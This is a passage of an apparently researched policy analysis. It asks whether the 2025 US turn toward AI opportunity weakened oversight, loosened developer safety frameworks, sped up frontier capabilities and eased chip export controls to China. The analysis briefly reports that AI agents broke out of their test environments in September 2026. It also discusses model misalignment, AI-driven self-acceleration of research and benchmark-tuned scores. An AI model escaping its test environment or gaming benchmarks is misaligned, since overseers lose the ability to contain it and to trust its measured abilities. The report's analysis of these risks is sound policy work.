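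The events of the autumn count more heavily against this reading. By September agents had broken out of their test environments, which is closer to a loss of control than anything that prompted the June order. If visible danger reliably brought oversight back, the government should have done more then than it did in June, but it accepted a voluntary pledge. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. The administration had reversed itself on cyberattacks and on who may use certain models, but not on binding rules.

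The other reading is that June showed the harm of having no rules ready. Anthropic received no written standard that Fable had failed and no procedure for an appeal. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for at least two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Improvised restrictions could also make developers more secretive about what their models can do, because disclosure might lead to a sudden ban. There is no sign yet that any company has become more secretive for this reason, and Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch.

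It is less clear how much of this harm came from the opportunity turn. The 2023 order had no standard for withdrawing a model either, so a government that had kept it would probably have had to improvise too, though it might have been less hostile to Anthropic. The Pentagon had already tried to label the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive, so the safety concern is difficult to separate from the Pentagon's feud with the company.

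Under the 2023 order, officials would at least have routinely received Anthropic's test results for Fable, provided the model's training exceeded the threshold. They could have compared the reported weakness with those results before acting. The 2025 turn therefore probably explains some of the haste and confusion of June 2026, but little of the gap in the law.

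## Did developers loosen their safety practices because of the turn?

Developers weakened several safety promises after January 2025, but the turn was probably a minor cause. The best evidence that it played any part comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave up a pledge to pause dangerous development and listed the political climate among its reasons. Competition explains more of the changes, and some of the loosening began while the 2023 order was still in force. Meanwhile, the leading developers put stronger safeguards on the models they sold.

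### What developers had promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, or pause if it could not add them in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months.

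At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. No government could enforce these promises. The deadline for publishing the frameworks fell in February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked the 2023 order.

Many companies published frameworks anyway. Meta released its first that February, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted one by early 2026. Some signatories did not publish full frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had none in mid-2026, and it urged France's Mistral to publish a full one. Neither company is American, so their failures are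 poor evidence about the effect of US policy.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI rewrote its framework on 15 April 2025, less than three months after the revocation. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has "High" capability if, for instance, it could help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. For "Critical" capability, such as designing a new and highly dangerous pathogen, it also promises safeguards during development.

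The most disputed addition lets OpenAI relax these requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause has some logic, because a safeguard on OpenAI's model prevents less harm if anyone can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's model. But a second source of dangerous help still adds risk if it is cheaper, better or easier to reach, and OpenAI would have a commercial interest in the question it was judging. If every developer adopted the clause, each could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company, which would in effect set the standard for all of them.

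OpenAI's other changes loosened some parts of the framework and tightened others. It stopped treating persuasion as a risk under the framework, which Fortune (2025) described as a move from mandatory to voluntary testing for disinformation. It also reduced nuclear and radiological risks to a research topic. But it gave AI self-improvement its own category and set out safeguards against models causing harm without a malicious user.

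Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a harsher criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They point out that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group or decide without it. This shows the framework is weak, but not that the turn weakened it. They also object that OpenAI can release models with "medium" capability for severe harm, but their example is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, before the turn.

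### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights had been a future requirement and is now a recommendation.

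Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, when the pressure to skimp on safety would be greatest.

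Anthropic offered more openness in exchange. It will publish a report on the overall risk of its models, including some it uses only internally, every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. In April 2026 it also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of these reports, according to Anthropic (2026).

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. But releasing an inadequately protected model would have been embarrassing under the old pledge, and a report admitting high risk is unlikely to cause the same alarm. Anthropic writes most of these reports without independent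 review.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do.

### Late model cards and shorter tests

A model card is a developer's published description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In 2025, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, which led British lawmakers to ask whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford University (2025). Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Such delays prevent outsiders from checking a company's tests while people are already using the model, though they don't show that the company skipped the tests.

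Stanford researchers also score how much developers disclose. Of the six companies they have scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. The comparison is imperfect. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers raised their standards and changed the questions that year, which can change the order. Meta's missing report and Google's delay are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the scoring.

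Testing time also appears to have shrunk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. In its framework from the same month, OpenAI gave a technical explanation. Advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training and so release them more often, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up. Automated tests can save time without making a model less safe, but they measure a danger only indirectly, for example by checking whether a model answers laboratory questions correctly. OpenAI reserved slower studies by human experts for cases where its safety group wants more evidence.

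### Safeguards that became stronger

While these promises and disclosures weakened, Anthropic strengthened its protection against biological and chemical misuse. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) credits its scaling policy with forcing it to develop them, and says that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Also in May 2025, however, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

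Other developers broadened what they examine. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models used only inside the company. Meta began to describe threats in more detail, and it pays outsiders who find flaws linked to catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a wide range of tests and uses different outside testers.

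Anthropic showed the most striking restraint when it withheld Mythos from general release, a decision it announced six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause. A company can therefore hold back a product without a written promise to do so, though withholding a release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping development. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of voluntary caution because the government had asked for it.

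None of this shows that the turn was harmless. Frameworks written before the turn called for stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and models became much more capable between 2024 and 2026. The safeguards should be compared with those the same models would have had under a government that pressed for them, which might have been stronger still.

### What independent scorecards found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has published the longest-running series of overall safety grades. It gathers evidence from company documents, press reports and a company survey. Independent experts then grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and preparation for extreme risks, and the institute averages the grades. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*,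 which quotes IEEE Spectrum, gives some grades from the first edition, which came out about six weeks before Trump took office.

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
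| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Four of the five American developers had higher grades in July 2026 than before the turn. If the turn had led to a general collapse in safety practice, these grades should have fallen.

However, the grades are not strictly comparable. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used eight reviewers and 35 indicators, while the July 2026 edition used seven reviewers and 37. The two new indicators cover safety incidents and military use, on which several companies drew criticism. Each reviewer also decides how much weight to give each indicator. Because the evidence is mostly public, a company can raise its grade by publishing more without making its models safer.

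Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28 in July 2026, 0.02 below the 2.3 it needed to keep its C+. Dropping from C+ to C in just one of the six equally weighted areas lowers that area's score by 0.3 and the total by 0.05, so OpenAI's lower grade may reflect a very small change in the reviewers' judgement. xAI had a larger fall, from D to F, and for the first time did not answer the institute's survey.

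Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. These views may explain why no company scored above a C+. They matter less for the trend, since a panel that is equally strict each time will still detect a change.

The grades also don't show differences between what companies promise and what they do. Anthropic kept its C+ in the edition that criticised it for abandoning its pledge. Safety practices were weak to begin with, even at the better companies. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only three of seven developers reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological terrorism or cyberattacks.

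### Loosening before 2025

Several of these changes have precedents from 2024, when Biden was president and the 2023 order was in force. That May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems more capable than humans, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week.

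Anthropic loosened its rules in October 2024. It extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because it found the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy made a more important change in a footnote. The 2023 version had allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the new version required much less. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.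 OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later.

The simpler explanation for Anthropic's October changes is that developers were already worried about being undercut by rivals when federal policy still favoured safety. The alternative is that Anthropic was preparing for a change of government, since the Republican platform had promised to repeal the 2023 order, but nothing in its account of the changes suggests this.

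### The reasons companies gave

OpenAI gave four reasons for its 2025 rewrite: more capable models would need stronger safeguards, frequent releases required faster tests, more companies were building frontier models, and the field had learned from experience. Government policy was not among these reasons. A company could easily leave out a political motive, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI had none.

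Anthropic was more forthcoming. When it announced version 3.0, it wrote that government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and it blamed the problems with its old policy on a combination of three things. First, the science of testing was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Second, the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve, and a RAND report had found that the highest level of security was not yet possible. Third, there was "an anti-regulatory political climate".

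These reasons are connected. Anthropic had always expected to need help to meet the most expensive requirements it had committed to. It thought that when a model reached a dangerous level, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. But ambiguous test results weakened its case, and a government opposed to regulation was less likely to listen, so Anthropic was left without the joint effort its commitments depended on.

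This is the strongest documentary evidence that the turn affected a developer's safety policy, but it is the company's own account, and blaming politics is more comfortable than admitting to a commercial motive. In the policy itself, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one stops while others continue. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

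The 2023 order would not have solved this problem, because a careless competitor could have complied while reporting weak safeguards. For a developer to keep a pledge to pause without losing ground to competitors, a government would have had to impose similar limits on every frontier developer. The turn reduced hope that Washington would eventually do so, and that hope may have mattered to a company deciding whether to keep its pledge.

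### Law and competition as other causes

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the index's grades fell at two of the five American companies and at two of the three Chinese ones, which US safety policy barely affects. If the turn were the main cause, developers that answer chiefly to the US government should have loosened more than the others. This is only weak evidence against a large effect from US policy, because there are so few companies and two of the Chinese developers have no grades from before the turn. Exposure to European rules does not predict the grades either. Meta's grade improved although it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI's got worse although it signed the code's chapter on safety.

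State and European law may have kept some company promises in place while discouraging firmer ones. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and Anthropic has a similar document. These rules limit how far a developer can retreat from its commitments. But California also makes a published framework binding, so a firm promise now carries a legal risk that it didn't in 2023. Anthropic replaced its policy less than eight weeks after California's law took effect. It did not cite the law as a reason for dropping the pledge, and keeping its legal commitments in another document may have reduced the risk, so the law's influence on that decision is only a possibility.

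Competition explains the changes better than either the turn or the new laws. It accounts for the changes made in 2024 and fits the wording of the later ones. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new promises depend on what rival developers do, not on what regulators do. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in frontier development in 2026, they likewise made it conditional. According to the Future of Life Institute, their proposals would require leading companies in several countries, including China, to stop together under terms that each could verify.

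The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model, on 20 January 2025, the same day that Trump revoked the 2023 order. The timing therefore can't show whether a company that hurried its tests that spring was responding to the release, the revocation, or both.

The two causes also reinforce each other. Regulation is the usual remedy when companies would all prefer to be careful but fear losing customers to a less careful competitor. Once a government rules out regulation, that fear becomes more reasonable. Williams and Freund conclude from this that if Anthropic believes only rules for everyone can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for them.

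### What can be attributed to the turn

The turn very probably contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge. The company said it did, and its explanation is plausible. It is much less likely that Anthropic would have kept the pledge intact without the turn. It had already given itself a way out in October 2024, and the security it had promised for later models would have been just as hard to build under a different president.

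The only evidence linking OpenAI's clause on rivals to the turn is the clause's date. Anthropic had a similar clause before the 2024 election, so competition is the more likely cause. Competition is also the more likely cause of shorter testing, which staff and reporters had described in 2024. A friendlier government may have made Google and Meta less worried about breaking a promise when they published documents late or not at all, but no public document shows this. The turn may have had more influence on companies that said nothing about their motives. xAI is the obvious candidate, but its falling grade does not show what caused the fall.

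How much these changes raised catastrophic risk depends on whether developers would have kept their old promises. Anthropic's pledge mattered only if the company would have stopped work on a dangerous model while its competitors continued. If Williams and Freund are right that this was always unlikely, losing the pledge added little risk. But even a small chance of such a pause could have been valuable, and more so as models approached the thresholds at which Anthropic had said it would stop.

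## Did opportunity-first policy speed up frontier AI development?

The 2025 turn probably sped up investment in AI a little and may speed up data-centre construction from 2027, but no public measurement shows that it made models improve faster. The spending boom began before Trump returned to office, and the clearest acceleration in public capability scores came in 2024. But the measurements are too coarse to rule out a speed-up of a month or two. Even that could matter for catastrophic risk if it left less time to prepare for dangerous models.

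### Three kinds of speed

Policy could speed up investment, construction or model capability, each after a different delay. A company can announce a $10 billion project in a day, but it usually needs around two years to build a large data centre and connect it to power, and then more time to train and test a model there. xAI was an exception in 2024, when it installed its first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in only 122 days.

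| Measure | What it could speed up | Earliest plausible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the 2023 order, January 2025 | Investment, if investors had feared stricter rules | Early 2025, or straight after the November 2024 election |
| Tax law, July 2025 | Investment in chips and other equipment | Second half of 2025 |
| Permitting order for data centres, July 2025 | Construction | 2027 for most new sites |
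| Programme to export American AI, July 2025 | Investment, through sales abroad | 2026 |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Scientific use of AI, and perhaps capability | 2026 or later |

The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents the last three measures as "reshaping the country". Only the Genesis Mission comes close to targeting capability directly. It brings 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and national laboratories, but its purpose is to use AI in science rather than to build better frontier models. Any effect of the turn on capability by late 2026 must therefore have come mostly through investment, because sites that companies began after the permitting order would rarely have been ready in time.

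### Spending before and after January 2025

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta own much of the computing power behind frontier AI. Their combined capital spending rose about 63% in 2024, from about $150 billion to $245 billion. In 2025 it rose about two-thirds, to a little over $400 billion. Spending grew almost as fast in the last year of Biden's presidency as in the first year of Trump's.

The companies' announcements from January 2025 also suggest that they had planned their spending earlier. On 3 January Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a financial year that was already half over. On 21 January OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure over four years, but construction at its first site in Texas had begun in 2024. On 24 January Meta announced a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion,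 too soon to be responding to any detailed policy. These companies could have been reacting to the election result, so only spending from before November 2024 gives a baseline that the result did not affect.

The four companies planned to increase their spending even faster in 2026. This could be a delayed effect of policy, but AI companies' revenue was also growing faster by then. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue pays for computing power and makes it easier to borrow money for more.

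The tax law was the most direct subsidy. Since July 2025 it has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. Under the old rules they could deduct 40% at once in 2025 and 20% in 2026, and had to spread the rest over six tax years. At the federal rate of 21%, a company that buys $1 billion of servers eventually saves $210 million in tax either way, but the new law gives it the money sooner. If the company discounts future money at 8% a year, getting it sooner is worth about $16 million on a 2025 purchase and $21 million on a 2026 purchase.

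The law therefore cut the price of equipment by about 2%, while companies were increasing their capital spending by about two-thirds in a year. The law matters more to a profitable company that is short of cash, because it moves about $100 million of the tax saving on a $1 billion purchase in 2025 into the first year. But most of the increase in spending must have had other causes.

### Investor expectations

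The strongest argument for a larger effect is that the turn toward opportunity removed investors' fear of strict AI regulation. A data centre takes many years to pay for itself, so investors have to guess what the law will be long after construction ends. Strict licensing or heavy liability could leave an expensive site underused. Some investors took this possibility seriously. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for example, cited AI regulation among their reasons for supporting Trump in 2024. Once the government had promised to remove obstacles, executives could also justify very large spending commitments to their boards as part of a national project, and could expect help if they ran into trouble.

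Sinha (2025) goes further in *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, arguing that deregulation helped push AI companies' valuations above what their businesses could support. Sinha draws on a speech in which Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, said that deregulation had preceded the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the 2009 financial crisis. Sinha argues by analogy and does not compare AI investment with what it would have been under the earlier policy.

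Sinha also concedes that the United States had no significant AI regulation before 2025 apart from Biden's order. Complying with the order's reporting rule would have cost companies little, so revoking the order saved investors almost nothing. They gained only a lower chance of stricter rules later, and some chance remained because California, New York and the EU kept regulating frontier developers.

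Competition gave companies enough reason to spend without encouragement from Washington. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI data, lists 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026 when the record for the most capable model passed from one company to another. A developer that had waited for clearer rules would have fallen behind.

Political cover probably affected when and where companies announced their projects, and it may have made some of them larger. It is unlikely to account for much of the total, because growth was about as fast before companies had it. If Sinha is right about a bubble, political cover could slow development in the long term, since a crash would leave developers with less money for new models.

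### Permits, power and memory chips

Trump's permitting order of 23 July 2025 directed federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and to make federal land available for them. Biden had already signed an order on 14 January 2025 offering federal sites for very large AI data centres, which were intended to be running by the end of 2027. Trump revoked that order when he signed his own. The effect of the turn is therefore only the difference between Trump's programme and Biden's, which also aimed to speed up building but attached more conditions about clean energy.

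Federal permits are also a minor obstacle for many projects, because most data centres stand on private land, where local and state governments make the main decisions. Two weeks after Trump signed the order, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre, and the developer had to pursue the project without annexation.

A permitting order could do little about two other shortages. New sites often wait years for a grid connection, and companies that want to generate their own electricity have to wait for gas turbines. Advanced AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes years to build. If memory is scarce, opening a data centre six months early may just mean a longer wait for chips.

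Some of the administration's other policies made building harder. Tariffs raised the price of imported steel, aluminium and copper, which are used in data centres and power lines. The law that let companies deduct the cost of equipment faster also ended tax credits for wind and solar power early, although solar farms are among the quickest power sources to build. It is therefore uncertain whether the administration's policies as a whole sped up construction before the end of 2026.

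### Looking for a break in the capability trend

If the policy turn had substantially sped up AI development, models should have started improving faster after January 2025. The best public measure of this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI anchors the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score means something only in comparison with other scores.

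Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, nine months before the turn, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

The record scores can also be split at the last record before Trump took office, which OpenAI's o1 set on 17 December 2024. The scores up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's data on record-setting models.

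| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 (126.2) | o1, 17 December 2024 (142.7) | 16.5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 (127.6) | o1, 17 December 2024 (142.7) | 15.1 | 22 |
| o1, 17 December 2024 (142.7) | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 (167) | 24.3 | 14 |
| o1, 17 December 2024 (142.7) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150) | 7.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150) | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 (167) | 17 | 16 |

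The best score rose by 15.1 points in the 252 days from April to December 2024, or about 22 points a year. Over the next 625 days it rose by 24.3 points, or about 14 a year. On this comparison, progress slowed after the turn. But the result depends on the starting point. If the first period begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, the earlier rate is only 9 points a year, and progress seems to have sped up by half. The 22-point rate partly reflects a one-off jump that came with reasoning models, while the 9-point rate includes a year in which the record hardly moved.

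Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a method that depends less on the choice of endpoints. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of four sets of scores and checks how well each predicts the later part. On three of the four sets, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Another curve could bend at whatever date best fitted the data, so the method could have favoured a bend in 2025, but it didn't. But several curves that steepen gradually did nearly as well, so a gradual speed-up after the turn remains possible.

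The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Changes in the index therefore may not reflect changes in what models can do for a scientist or an attacker.

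Epoch also re-estimates old scores whenever it adds new models and benchmarks. By November 2026 the record was 174, according to Globaia, but in that edition GPT-4's score had fallen from 126 to 122. The seven-point difference between September's record of 167 and November's could therefore reflect a change in the scale rather than progress.

These data could not reveal a moderate effect. If the turn made models improve 10% faster from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, then without it the index would have risen by 12.9 points a year instead of 14.2, and Astra would have scored about 2.2 points lower. By comparison, the 90% interval that Epoch AI gives for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, is 6.4 points wide.

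Task-length measurements can't show whether opportunity-first policy sped up frontier AI development either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Globaia reports that this length doubled about every 129 days from 2023 to April 2026, when it reached roughly 17 hours. But METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are not hard enough. By early December 2026, the length would have been about 63 hours if it had kept doubling at that rate, or about 92 hours if it had sped up to doubling every 100 days. Both figures are above 16 hours, so METR could not have told them apart with its current tasks.

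### The acceleration inside Anthropic

The best evidence that progress sped up after the turn comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data, staff and the scores of unreleased models from August to October 2026. METR found that index scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

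The public record shows much less of this acceleration because some models are not public. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace did not change, apart from a single step up at Mythos. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration it measured fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with competitors, or the competitors' earlier models may have had inflated scores because their developers had tuned them to the benchmarks.

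By October 2025, the turn toward opportunity could have had an effect through investment. But most of the opportunity measures would have increased training compute, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR roughly guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. That leaves about a fifth for everything else, including new methods, more staff and any effect of policy. Policy could also have contributed indirectly to Anthropic's use of AI, since running thousands of AI assistants takes a lot of computing power.

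Outsiders cannot check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

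### Would a small speed-up matter?

An increase of 10% over those 20 months would have put the frontier about two months ahead. The administration took roughly that long to get from the Mythos announcement to the order of June 2026. If a dangerous model arrives two months sooner, the government therefore loses the time for about one such response. The loss is small if officials would have wasted that time, and large if they were close to having a defence ready.

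The loss would be greater if AI research has begun to speed itself up. Globaia describes two ways forecasters read METR's result, and METR's data fit both. If Anthropic's acceleration was a single jump, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each improvement speeds up the next, 2027 will bring four to five years of progress, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Two months at that pace would bring eight to ten months of progress at the old rate, so a minor push from policy in 2025 could deprive governments and safety researchers of far more preparation than it seemed to at the time.

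## Did looser chip export controls intensify the race with China?

Looser chip export controls probably did little to intensify the race with China before late 2026, because few of the chips the Trump administration newly allowed had reached Chinese developers. Those developers may have gained more by renting advanced American chips in other countries, which the US did not clearly prohibit until November 2026. It is uncertain whether a smaller American lead makes a catastrophe more likely.

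### What changed, and when

The US has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Biden's last major addition, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, mostly concerned other countries. Close allies could have bought chips freely, but the rule would have capped sales to most countries, making it harder for Chinese companies to get chips through them.

| Date | Step | Legal form | China's access |
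|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden issues the AI Diffusion Rule, to apply from May | Interim final rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Letter to the company | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Announcement | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume and asks for 15% of the revenue | Licences | Looser |
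| September–November 2025 | Commerce extends its blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms at least half own, then suspends this for a year | Interim final rule, then suspension | Tighter, then looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 | Announcement | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce starts to consider H200 licences case by case | Final rule | Looser |
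| March 2026 | Commerce withdraws its draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule | Unpublished draft | No change |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access and sales to five more countries | Interim final rule | Tighter |

Nvidia had designed the H20 to be slow enough to sell legally in China under Biden's rules. The April 2025 restriction was therefore stricter than Biden's policy, and its reversal mostly restored what he had allowed. The H200 decision departed from his policy by allowing a chip he had barred. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's peak computing speed and is powerful enough to train advanced models.

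Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by ending the presumption that officials would refuse a licence. Sellers must certify that American customers will not wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Sellers may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in its announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

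The November 2026 rule instead tightened controls. It requires a licence for chips that an exporter knows will go into a data centre giving Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after officials had said they would not enforce it.

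The threshold for a significant amount is low. The bureau sets it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

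Congress may tighten the controls further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that three bills had cleared the last obstacle to being added to the annual defence bill, though none was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports were needed, according to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury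 Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

The turn toward AI opportunity explains only part of the loosening. The administration had called in its Action Plan for stricter enforcement of chip controls, and its decision to allow H200 sales followed trade negotiations with China and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A president with the same AI policy but different trade goals might have kept the ban.

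### Few of the permitted chips arrived

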